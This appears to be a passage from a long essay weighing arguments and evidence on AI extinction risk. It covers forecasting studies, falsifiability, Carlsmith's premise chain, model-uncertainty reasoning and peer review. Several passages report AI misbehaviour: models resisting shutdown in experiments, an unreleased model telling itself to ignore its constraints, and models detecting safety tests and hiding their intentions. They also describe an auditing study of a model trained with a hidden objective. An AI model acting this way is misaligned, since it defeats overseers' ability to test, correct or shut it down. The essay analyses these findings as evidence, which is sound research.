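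The last explanation was that the groups reason differently about the future in general. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly and that theories about it usually fail. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out this century, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something smarter.

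Either side can argue from a chain of uncertain steps. Sceptics multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, while concerned participants multiplied the probabilities of everything that must go right for it to survive. Each group got a small number, and neither made an arithmetic error. The two groups disagree about what happens by default when a step fails, and adding more steps to the calculations will not settle that.

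### The dispute over what the result shows

The Forecasting Research Institute posted a summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024), on the Effective Altruism Forum that March. A superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, but not on this project, commented that the results were bad news for the concerned side. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade smart people with good forecasting records is an "extremely strong signal" that an argument isn't good enough to be an exception. The commenter added that superforecasters had little to lose by admitting a mistake, while AI safety researchers would have to give up the belief that they were among the most important people in history.

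Another commenter replied that the records were for geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several concerned participants had records as good or better. The first commenter granted that this was no reason to trust the sceptics' 0.1%, and claimed only that careful people had found the argument weak, which is stronger evidence about the argument than about the true level of risk.

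A more damaging reply was that the institute had chosen these people *because* they were sceptical. Failing to persuade them is much weaker evidence than failing to persuade superforecasters picked at random. One of the two domain experts in the sceptical group thought it was still some evidence, since the sceptics could have found flaws in their early thinking and raised their estimates by a few points. The first commenter then pointed to the 2022 tournament, where the superforecasters had not been chosen for their views and had barely changed their estimates either.

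Selecting people who were not persuaded earlier weakens the evidence from their later refusals. Suppose as before that a sound argument can move 60% of careful people and an unsound one 20%, and that half of those it can move had already moved in 2022. The institute then recruits from the people who are left. If the argument is sound, 30 in every 70 of them can still be moved, and if it is unsound, 10 in every 90 can. The probability of a refusal is therefore 57% if the argument is sound and 89% if it is unsound, a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1.6. Eleven independent refusals give a ratio of 1 to 129, compared with 1 to 2,048 without the selection. If everyone who could be moved had moved in 2022, the second study would have failed whether or not the argument was sound, so its failure would be no evidence. The only evidence from failed persuasion would then come from the tournament, where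 debate was slow and many experts dropped out.

Failure to persuade also counts against the sceptics' arguments. Eleven worried people heard the best of those arguments for eight weeks, and hardly any of them gave the arguments as a reason for changing their forecasts. If a sound case for scepticism would have persuaded most careful people, its failure to persuade most of this group is evidence against it by the same formula. The evidence from the two failures cancels out unless one group was more responsive to good arguments than the other. The commenter's point about motives suggests that the sceptics were more responsive, but their stated distrust of theoretical arguments suggests otherwise, at least on this subject.

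One defence of the concerned side is that it needed a longer argument because it was predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic could simply say that nothing like this had ever happened. The first commenter accepted this as an explanation but not as a defence, because arguing well for a position that is hard to argue for doesn't make it more likely to be true. Another participant asked whether concerned people trust long arguments on other subjects. Trusting them only about AI could be special pleading. Rosenberg and colleagues did not test this and list it as a question for future research.

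The first commenter, the superforecaster, was more impressed by the short argument that if we create agents more powerful than ourselves, they could end up in charge. Even a sceptic who rejects every five-step argument has to answer that one. The study's results are therefore better evidence against confidence in a detailed account of how extinction would happen than against the possibility of extinction.

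### A public event at Harvard

An audience that had come to hear the case for AI extinction risk changed its views more readily. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a book talk that Soares himself gave at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

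About 180 people attended, and 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after. The main question was adapted from AI Impacts' question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, with an instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, and the mean, calculated from the midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most respondents (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

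| Earlier exposure to the arguments | Respondents | Went up | No change | Went down | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

The remaining respondent had heard nothing at all about the arguments before.

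Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall shift, comparing the observed split of 29 up and 6 down with the assumption that people who changed their answers were equally likely to move either way. This is strong evidence that the audience moved upwards, but it doesn't measure whether the argument is sound, because a persuasive but unsound argument would have produced the same split. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the argument from the social pressure of answering just after hearing it.

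People who have already heard an argument should change their estimates less when they hear it again, even if it is excellent, because their estimates already take it into account. A failure to persuade experts therefore doesn't show that the case for extinction impresses only people who know little about it. The experts were also self-described, and only two of them changed their estimates. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing, but they call the finding tentative.

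The estimates from before the talk are more informative. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, those who had already heard a lot about them should have started with higher estimates than the newcomers, but Kestin and Soares found no significant difference. By the end, people with less exposure tended to give higher estimates than people with more. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

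This pattern would appear if people overreacted to the argument when they first heard it, then became less alarmed as they met objections. It would also appear if the only newcomers who went to a talk with that title were already alarmed. Surveying the same people again a few months later, along with a comparison group that heard a talk by a sceptic, would help distinguish between these explanations.

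## Arguments that cannot be tested directly

Many critics think the case for AI extinction risk cannot be tested. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument on Lex Fridman's podcast. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to reconstruct the reasoning of Fridman's guests premise by premise. Two doctoral students who reviewed a sample accepted 196 of 200 reconstructions without reservation. In the reconstruction of his reasoning, Andreessen holds that arguments about existential risk make no testable predictions and are therefore closer to religion than to science. He also thinks they contradict themselves by imagining an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but follows its rules blindly.

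Khlaaf makes the same comparison with religion in the CNN story that Scripps News carried. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book isn't filled with the evidence readers would expect from its title. They have a stake in this debate because they work at an AI company, and their paper begins by mentioning critics who say their work will destroy the world.

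People who call an argument unfalsifiable may mean that it can't be tested, that it hasn't passed any test, or that its defenders would not accept any result as evidence against it. One of these can be true without the others.

### Whether a test is possible

The philosopher Karl Popper popularized the idea that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would contradict it. He did not require that the observation be practical or safe to make. By this standard, "if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die" is falsifiable because people could build superintelligence and survive, though no one would be alive to confirm the claim if it were true.

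Popper's standard gives no advantage to the opposite claim, that AI will never cause extinction. Only extinction would contradict that claim, so nobody could find out that it was false, and no number of safe years would prove it true.

A prediction is easier to test if it has a date. According to Lawfare, Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that superintelligence would end in disaster but spend little time forecasting how soon it might arrive. Years without superintelligence therefore can't count as evidence against their view.

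Scientists study other catastrophes that nobody can safely create as an experiment. No country has fought a full nuclear war, but climate scientists have predicted that smoke from burning cities would rise into the stratosphere and block sunlight for years. They can check parts of this theory against volcanic eruptions and large wildfires. In 2017, for example, the sun heated smoke from fires in British Columbia, and the smoke rose high into the stratosphere, much as the models of nuclear winter require.

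### Whether the argument has passed any test

Evidence supports parts of the argument for extinction risk. Many pessimists correctly predicted rapid progress in AI, and models in experiments have resisted shutdown. But nobody has tested how a superintelligent system would behave, or whether it could overcome the physical obstacles to killing everyone. Xing told CNN that laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences, which the later steps of the standard argument don't yet have.

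The evidence about present systems is mostly reassuring. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged them incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding what they do, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Researchers can measure all of these abilities and watch for improvements.

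Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* reports that one contributor to MIT Technology Review sees no realistic route to extinction from current AI capabilities. Most pessimists would agree, so this view does little to show which side is right.

### Whether defenders would accept a contrary result

This complaint is about the people who make the argument rather than the argument itself, and it is false of at least some of them. When the Forecasting Research Institute brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the worried ones named results that would lower their estimates of the risk.

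The complaint is stronger against one of Soares's replies. He answered the suggestion that an AI might seize nuclear weapons by saying that the real worry is an AI that could start from almost nothing and end up with its own nuclear weapons or something more advanced. If greater intelligence can get round every obstacle, then no fact about laboratories or launch systems can lower his estimate, but such facts shouldn't raise it either. For example, an army connecting its nuclear controls to the internet shouldn't alarm someone who took no reassurance from their being cut off.

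A similar problem arises when a model behaves well in a safety test. Pessimists point out that a dangerous model might recognise the test and hide its intentions, so good behaviour proves little. Critics suspect that this lets pessimists count any result in their favour, which would violate probability theory. As with the forecasters' cruxes, a reader's estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely that result is, must average out to the reader's present estimate. If failing the test would raise the probability that a model is dangerous, passing must therefore lower it.

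Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model has dangerous goals. She expects a dangerous model to fail a safety test 80% of the time and a safe one to fail it 40% of the time. A failure would raise her estimate to 46%, and a pass would lower it to 12.5%. Then she learns that models can often detect when they are being tested, which makes both kinds behave better. She now expects a dangerous model to fail 30% of the time and a safe one 20%. A failure would raise her estimate to 39%, and a pass would lower it only to 27%.

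Pessimists can reasonably say that a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of safety. But to treat it as evidence of danger, they would have to believe that dangerous models pass more often than safe ones, and then they should treat a failed test as evidence of safety.

### Applying the same standard to reassurance

Confident claims of safety have the same weaknesses. LeCun expects engineers to give future AI systems explicit objectives and guardrails, but nobody has built a system of that kind that outperforms humans, so his plan is also untested. The security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, in Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*, dismisses the scenarios as science fiction that appeals to childish thinking. That may describe the people who believe them, but it isn't evidence about future AI.

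*Big bang, low bar* criticises an editorial in the journal Nature that treated warnings like Stuart Russell's as fearmongering. The essay holds that a danger this grave deserves attention even if it is unlikely, and that anyone who dismisses it needs great expertise and near-certainty, which Nature's editors can't have had. This argument is a good reason to take the warnings seriously, but it doesn't support any particular probability, because a 1% risk of extinction and a 20% risk would both deserve attention.

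Some sceptics have made claims that later events could test. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding it implausible, at each generation of OpenAI's GPT models, that AI would get more intelligent. Alexander was challenging Pinker to a debate and is not neutral, but anyone who did reason that way has been wrong several times.

Marcus makes a bolder prediction, telling readers not to worry about extinction by 2030. His claim has a date and will probably prove right. But Hubinger's estimate also implies that survival to 2030 is very likely, so survival would be weak evidence about which of them understands the danger better.

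### Testing premises when nobody can test the conclusion

Researchers can test the premises of the standard argument separately, at least in weaker systems. The table gives one observation for and one against each premise.

| Premise | Would raise confidence in it | Would lower confidence in it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will outperform humans | AI completes research projects that would take people years | Progress stalls for years despite heavy spending |
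| It will have unintended goals | Models pursue the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations, even after much safety training | More capable models do what their developers meant, even in unfamiliar situations |
| It will resist interference | Resistance to shutdown grows more common as models improve | Resistance grows rarer as models improve |
| It will have the means to kill everyone | AI overcomes physical obstacles that defeat human specialists | Physical obstacles defeat specialists even with strong AI help |
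| People won't correct it in time | Auditors miss faults that testers have planted | Auditors find planted faults, including ones a model tries to hide |

Some of these tests already exist. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not see its internal workings or training data, failed. This is mild evidence that people could correct a faulty AI if they had full access to it, though the model was much less capable than the systems pessimists fear.

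An observation is evidence in the dispute only to the extent that the two sides predicted it differently. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed more cases of its models misbehaving. In one, Scripps News reports, an unreleased model told itself to ignore the normal constraints on its work.

A pessimist sees a system that treated its developers' rules as an obstacle, as the standard argument predicts. A sceptic can see an ordinary defect that the company found before releasing the model, and might add that a model trained on human writing will sometimes imitate people who break rules. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* takes this view of the Hugging Face break-in, describing it as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games and met poor security.

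Both readings fit the disclosure, because both sides expected something like it. If a pessimist would have given a 95% chance to at least one such case in 2026 and a sceptic 85%, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1. A reader who started with a 20% probability that the pessimists are right about AI's goals should move to 22%. The number of cases doesn't help much unless the reader also knows how many tasks the models did and how closely OpenAI was watching. Better monitoring will find more misbehaviour even if models are improving.

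Later observations could be more informative. Suppose OpenAI trains the behaviour away and a more capable successor starts doing it again, this time in secret. If pessimists had given that a 50% chance and sceptics 10%, the ratio would be 5, and the reader's estimate would rise from 20% to 56%. Suppose instead that the rate of misbehaviour halves with each new model. If pessimists had given that a 20% chance and sceptics 60%, her estimate would fall from 20% to about 8%. Both sides would need to write down their predictions in advance, because almost anyone can explain afterwards why they expected the result.

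Superintelligent systems may not behave like current models, which weakens all such tests. Suppose that, if current models were a good guide to later ones, a result would be 80% likely on one view and 20% likely on the other, a likelihood ratio of 4. If there is only a 50% chance that they are a good guide, and the result would otherwise be 50% likely on both views, the likelihoods become 65% and 35%, and the ratio falls to about 1.9. This point applies equally to good and bad behaviour in current models, though pessimists often use it to discount good behaviour.

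Truong and colleagues suggest that much of the dispute is about questions that cannot be tested directly. They found little disagreement about values and a great deal about how AI will develop and whether its designers can anticipate what it will do. They traced seven points of difference between LeCun and Yampolskiy to three underlying ones. LeCun expects gradual progress that leaves time for guardrails, while Yampolskiy expects systems that keep modifying themselves. LeCun also thinks good AIs could be used against rogue ones, and that people always develop countermeasures to new technology. Yampolskiy's reply to both points is that an existential risk allows no second chance.

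Truong and colleagues call all three questions researchable, which seems optimistic. Researchers can measure how gradual progress is and have AI systems defend a network against other AI systems, but they can't learn from experience what happens after a mistake that nobody survives.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most direct attempt to test the premise about means comes from RAND, an American research organisation best known for its work on nuclear strategy. *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Vermeer, 2025), an article in Scientific American, describes the project, which Vermeer proposed and carried out with colleagues. They tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. A single convincing scenario would have refuted it.

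The team examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate. Vermeer thinks that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. According to Gulf News, the team judged that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons because of strict safeguards, but said this could change if armed forces made AI part of the chain of decisions.

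The team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 830,000 alive, many of them in isolated places, so the AI would need some way to find and kill the rest. To make the planet uninhabitable, the AI would need to manufacture enormous quantities of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, without anyone stopping it.

Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely difficult but that he couldn't rule it out. An AI would need four things, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* stresses that it would need all of them:

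- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to win human help and conceal its plans for long enough
- the ability to keep operating after society collapsed

The study is good evidence against the idea that extinction would be easy. A reader who assumed that any nuclear war or lethal virus would kill everyone should lower her estimate of the risk. The study also identifies warning signs that governments could look for, such as AI in nuclear decision-making or factories that can run without people.

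The study by Vermeer's team is weaker evidence about superintelligence. Vermeer says that none of his scenarios could happen by accident, and his list of requirements includes an AI that aims to cause human extinction. In the standard argument, though, extinction can be a side effect of some other goal. The team also had to use weapons and technologies that people already understand, whereas Soares fears ones that nobody has thought of.

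That reply leaves the premise about means resting entirely on an expectation about how much intelligence can achieve, if the scenarios people can describe turn out to be too difficult to carry out and those they can't describe can't be investigated. Gulf News reports that Coxon has admitted specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey". A grandmaster's opponent can't describe the moves that will beat him either, but he has watched grandmasters beat other people, whereas nobody has watched a superintelligence do anything.

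### Carlsmith's six premises

Even if researchers could test every step, someone would still have to combine the results. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known attempt in 2021. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he estimated the probability that, by 2070, AI would seek power in ways its developers never intended and thereby cause an existential catastrophe. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

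| Carlsmith's premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People will be able to build AI that plans strategically and outperforms humans at important tasks, and to afford it | 65% |
| They will have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some deployed systems will seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
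| The problem will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss of power will be an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, which is an estimate for existential catastrophe and not for extinction alone.

Carlsmith asked other researchers to review the report and give their own figures. Their overall estimates ranged from well below 0.001% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Breaking the question into parts showed where the reviewers disagreed but did not bring them closer to agreement.

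Sceptics have reasons to distrust long chains of premises. Small errors compound. Lowering each of Carlsmith's figures by ten percentage points gives an overall probability of 1.6%, while raising each by ten (with the last capped at 100%) gives 12.7%. A chain may also leave out a premise, and if the missing premise had a 50% chance of being true, the correct answer would be half of what he calculated.

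Vivid stories also make unlikely events seem likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked other forecasters to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, but the estimates for it were about three times as high. A reader who has just finished a detailed account of an AI takeover may overestimate the likelihood of its steps for the same reason.

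Multiplying probabilities can also make a risk look too small. Yudkowsky calls this the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and Soares raised the same problem in his review. In the best-known example, from August 2015, the election analyst Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each stage, which made his overall chance about 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

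It is easy to underestimate the chance that all of an argument's premises are true when they share a cause. Suppose a reader thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that each of six premises has a 90% chance of being true if it is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy. Each premise then has a 60% chance on its own, and multiplying the six together gives 4.7%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, which is 26.6%. Once the early premises have come true, the reader has good reason to think that AI is hard to control, so she should give the later ones much more than 60%.

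Carlsmith's method accounts for dependence between premises, because each probability he multiplies assumes that the earlier premises hold. In practice, people find it hard to estimate probabilities this way. Many are also reluctant to give any step more than 90%, however obvious it is, and each extra step at 90% cuts the total by another tenth. The product also leaves out other routes to catastrophe, such as deliberate misuse.

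So a long chain justifies wide uncertainty, but not always a low estimate. A reader can check her result by also multiplying the probabilities of everything that would have to go right, as the worried forecasters did. If she gets a 5% chance of catastrophe by one method and a 20% chance of avoiding it by the other, she has made a mistake, because the two should add up to 100%.

People still quote Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, but he raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. In a 2023 essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argued that people who expect to worry more when they encounter more capable AI should worry more now. When he announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he still put the chance that such technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits.

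### When the safety argument may be wrong

A calculation can have flaws that its author hasn't noticed. The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg showed how to allow for this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that the argument about its probability is sound. With a vertical bar meaning "given that", the formula is:

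P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

An expert who calculates that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance has worked out only P(X|A), the probability of the disaster (X) if the argument (A) is sound. The argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves something out, or its arithmetic contains a mistake. If the chance of such a failure is much greater than one in a billion, it can matter more than the calculated probability.

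Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg applied the formula to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that started up in 2008. Some people feared that its collisions would create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists answered that they didn't expect the machine to produce black holes, and that any it did produce should evaporate at once. They also pointed out that cosmic rays strike the Earth with more energy than the collider can achieve and haven't destroyed it.

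A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, but one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. So the physicists also considered white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes and have survived for a very long time.

To see how the formula works, suppose that this safety argument gives a probability of one in a billion. Suppose also that it has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000:

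P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/10,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

The result is about a hundred times the original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. With 8.3 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths rises from about 8 to about 840.

These inputs are only illustrative, and the 1 in 10,000 is the hardest to defend. Even if the safety argument is flawed, the collider could still be safe for reasons that nobody had stated properly. Independent arguments can also greatly reduce the estimated risk. If two independent arguments each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and either was enough to show that the machine was safe, the chance that both had failed would be one in a million. The total risk would then be only about 10% above the original one in a billion. Ord and his colleagues praised the physicists' thoroughness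 but noted that all of their theories might still be inadequate.

For AI, the formula mostly counts against extreme estimates. Suppose someone believes he has shown that AI can't cause extinction. If there is a 5% chance that his argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of extinction if it is, his estimate should be 0.5%, not zero. If a pessimist believes he has shown that extinction is certain, but his argument has the same 5% chance of being flawed and the risk would then be 20%, his estimate should be 96%. To justify his estimate of 99.99%, Yampolskiy would have to be almost sure that his reasoning contains no mistake. Arguments about superintelligence are much less secure than calculations about particle collisions, so the chance of a flaw is probably higher than 5% in both cases.

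Estimates nearer the middle are less sensitive to doubt about the argument behind them. A person who puts the risk at 10% if her argument is sound and 5% if it isn't will end up between the two, however much she doubts the argument. The formula doesn't determine the 5% figure, and optimists and pessimists start from different assumptions about what happens by default when they choose it.

### Two calculations about nuclear weapons

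In 1942, while American physicists were planning the atomic bomb, Edward Teller raised the possibility that it would heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse, starting a reaction that might spread around the world. Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and the first test went ahead in July 1945. In a report completed in 1946, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller made assumptions that favoured ignition and found that the hot air would still lose energy faster than fusion could replace it. They still thought the argument was complex enough to deserve further work.

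Nine years after the first test, American physicists seriously underestimated the power of another bomb. On 1 March 1954, they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers had counted on lithium-6 to produce tritium, which feeds the fusion reaction, and had treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But fast neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced a lot more tritium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September.

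In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord points out that physicists got one of these two calculations right and the other wrong. Two cases can't establish an error rate, but they show that brilliant people with a well-tested theory can overlook something important.

The two calculations also had different aims. The scientists who studied ignition only had to show that the reaction would lose more energy than it gained, so they could exaggerate the danger at each step and check that the conclusion still held. The designers of the Bravo bomb needed an accurate figure for its power, and neglecting one reaction made their figure badly wrong. An argument that leaves a wide margin for error is much safer to rely on than a best guess, even when equally good scientists produce both.

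A physicist can calculate how fast hot air radiates energy, but nobody has an equation for deriving a superintelligent AI's goals from how its developers trained it. As a result, neither optimists nor pessimists can say how wrong their assumptions could be before their conclusions no longer held.

After the Castle Bravo nuclear test produced a much larger explosion than predicted, the weapon designers corrected their assumptions about lithium-7 and continued testing. LeCun compares AI safety to the development of jet engines, which engineers made safer over decades. His comparison assumes that people will also be able to recover from most mistakes with AI and correct them. Yampolskiy expects at least one mistake to be as catastrophic as a nuclear explosion that ignited the atmosphere, which would leave no one to correct it.

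## Standing in online communities and peer-reviewed consensus

Even when nobody can test an argument directly, people can check its reasoning. Most of the people who first checked the argument for AI extinction risk did so on mailing lists, blogs and forums, when academic journals took little interest. Some critics treat that history as a reason to ignore the argument, while many of its defenders think people online examined it harder than journal reviewers would have.

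### From mailing lists to LessWrong

The worry is older than the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among the founding figures of computing who raised it. Few academics followed it up. In the 1990s, people discussed it on mailing lists such as Extropians, whose members included Yudkowsky, Hanson and Bostrom. Yudkowsky later wrote a long series of essays for Overcoming Bias, a blog he shared with Hanson, and these became the founding texts of LessWrong, which he launched in February 2009.

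Parts of the argument reached journals. Bostrom defined existential risk in a 2002 paper and argued for instrumental convergence in the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2012. But in 2013 he noted that Scopus, a database of academic papers, listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Carlsmith's six-premise argument first circulated online as a report, and the reviewers who commented on it could not block it or require changes.

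On LessWrong, members earn standing mainly by writing things other members like. Votes on a post or comment raise or lower its author's score, called karma, and posts with more karma stay prominent for longer. Members with a lot of karma also get stronger votes. If a veteran's vote is worth eight points and a newcomer's is worth one, four veterans can outvote thirty newcomers. Members who already have high standing therefore have the most influence over who gains it. The site tries to limit this by letting readers vote separately on whether a comment is worth reading and whether they agree with it.

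A post gains credibility if it survives a long thread of critical comments, and its author may gain a reputation that leads to a job or a grant. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as channels through which the field's ideas spread. Someone without a degree can get noticed this way, which is much harder at a university. But funders often read the same forums as applicants.

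### What peer review checks

A journal editor typically sends a manuscript to at least two specialists, whose names are kept from the authors. Many journals hide the authors' names from the reviewers too. The reviewers recommend accepting the paper, rejecting it or asking for changes, and the paper may go through several rounds of review before the editor decides. Reviewers are supposed to check whether the methods support the conclusions, and whether the authors know the earlier research and add something to it. They rarely repeat an experiment or reanalyse the raw data, so they can miss honest mistakes and are poorly equipped to catch fraud.

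Reviewers also can't check facts that nobody knows. A reviewer of AI Impacts' survey could examine how the team chose its respondents and worded its questions, but not whether the chance of extinction is really 5%. A reviewer of a philosophy paper on superintelligence can find an invalid step or a missing objection, but knows no more than anyone else about how such a system would behave. A journal that publishes an estimate of extinction risk is therefore endorsing the quality of the study, not the accuracy of the estimate.

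Most academics think peer review is worthwhile. In a survey by Mark Ware, 89% said it had improved their last published paper, although having had that paper accepted may have biased them towards saying so. Citation data from economics provide more objective evidence. David Card and Stefano DellaVigna followed papers submitted to four leading journals and found that those with stronger recommendations from reviewers later received more citations.

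### Two committees, the same papers

In machine learning, conferences do most of the reviewing that journals do in other fields. NeurIPS, one of the most prestigious, has twice tested its own process by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and returned to its data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The organisers of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment on a larger scale, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results.

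| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers that split the committees | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected if they had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee would have rejected | 49% | 51% |

(The 580 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews.)

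A different committee would therefore have replaced about half the papers at either conference. The committees agreed more than they would have by chance, but not by a wide margin. In 2021, one committee's acceptance of a paper raised the probability that the other would accept it from 23% to 49%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. The committees agreed even less about the best work. One chose 29 papers for special prominence and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

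Much of the disagreement was about taste. Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as the sum of a quality that all reviewers could see, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. After removing leniency, they found that the other two parts accounted for almost equal shares of the remaining variation. Novelty and importance are partly matters of opinion. In a related survey in 2021, even co-authors ranking their joint papers disagreed about a third of the time over which was better.

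The 2014 reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the 414 papers accepted that year. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, those with lower scores tended to get fewer citations. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the pattern suggests that acceptance is better evidence that a paper isn't bad than that it is important.

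The 2021 experiment also suggests how often reviewers miss serious errors. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that four papers accepted by one committee had what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. The two committees made 401 acceptances in total, so at least about 1% were mistakes of this kind. The true rate is probably higher, because the experiment couldn't reveal flaws that both committees missed.

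### What forums and journals do well

The two systems fail in different ways.

| | Forums such as LessWrong | Journals and conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Anyone can object, but nobody has to read a post | At least two specialists must read the paper, but few other people do before it appears |
| Speed | Hours or days | Months or years |
| Openness to outsiders | Writers need no qualifications, but must learn the local vocabulary | Anyone may submit, but reviewers are nearly all academics or professional researchers |
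| Independence | Readers see one another's votes and comments, and may share friends and funders | Reviewers usually write their first reports separately, but may share their field's assumptions |
| Records | Objections and replies stay public, but authors can edit their posts | Papers have a fixed version and formal corrections, but most journals keep the reviews private |

Independent judgment matters most for the extinction argument. Public votes and comments can easily start a cascade, in which people follow earlier opinions instead of forming their own, while separate reports from anonymous reviewers avoid this. Forums are better at catching a mistake that is easy to demonstrate once noticed, because thousands of people might notice it and any of them can say so.

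Some institutions combine features of online communities and peer review. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of papers it accepts, and LessWrong holds an annual review in which members reassess posts that are at least a year old. The LessWrong review is a useful check on first impressions, but most of its voters belong to the community that originally liked the posts.

### A mistake in an expert survey

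A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum caught an error in the first report of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in November 2025. According to the institute, the average expert thought there was a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, in which AI would do such things as write prize-worthy novels and develop new cancer cures. But the question, on page 104, asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario matched reality best, rather than how likely the scenario was.

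Those are different quantities, just as forecasting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is different from giving her a 55% chance of winning. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 60% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% to choose the rapid scenario anyway. She therefore thinks the most likely vote share is 90%. Reporting that figure as her probability of rapid progress would overstate it by 30 percentage points.

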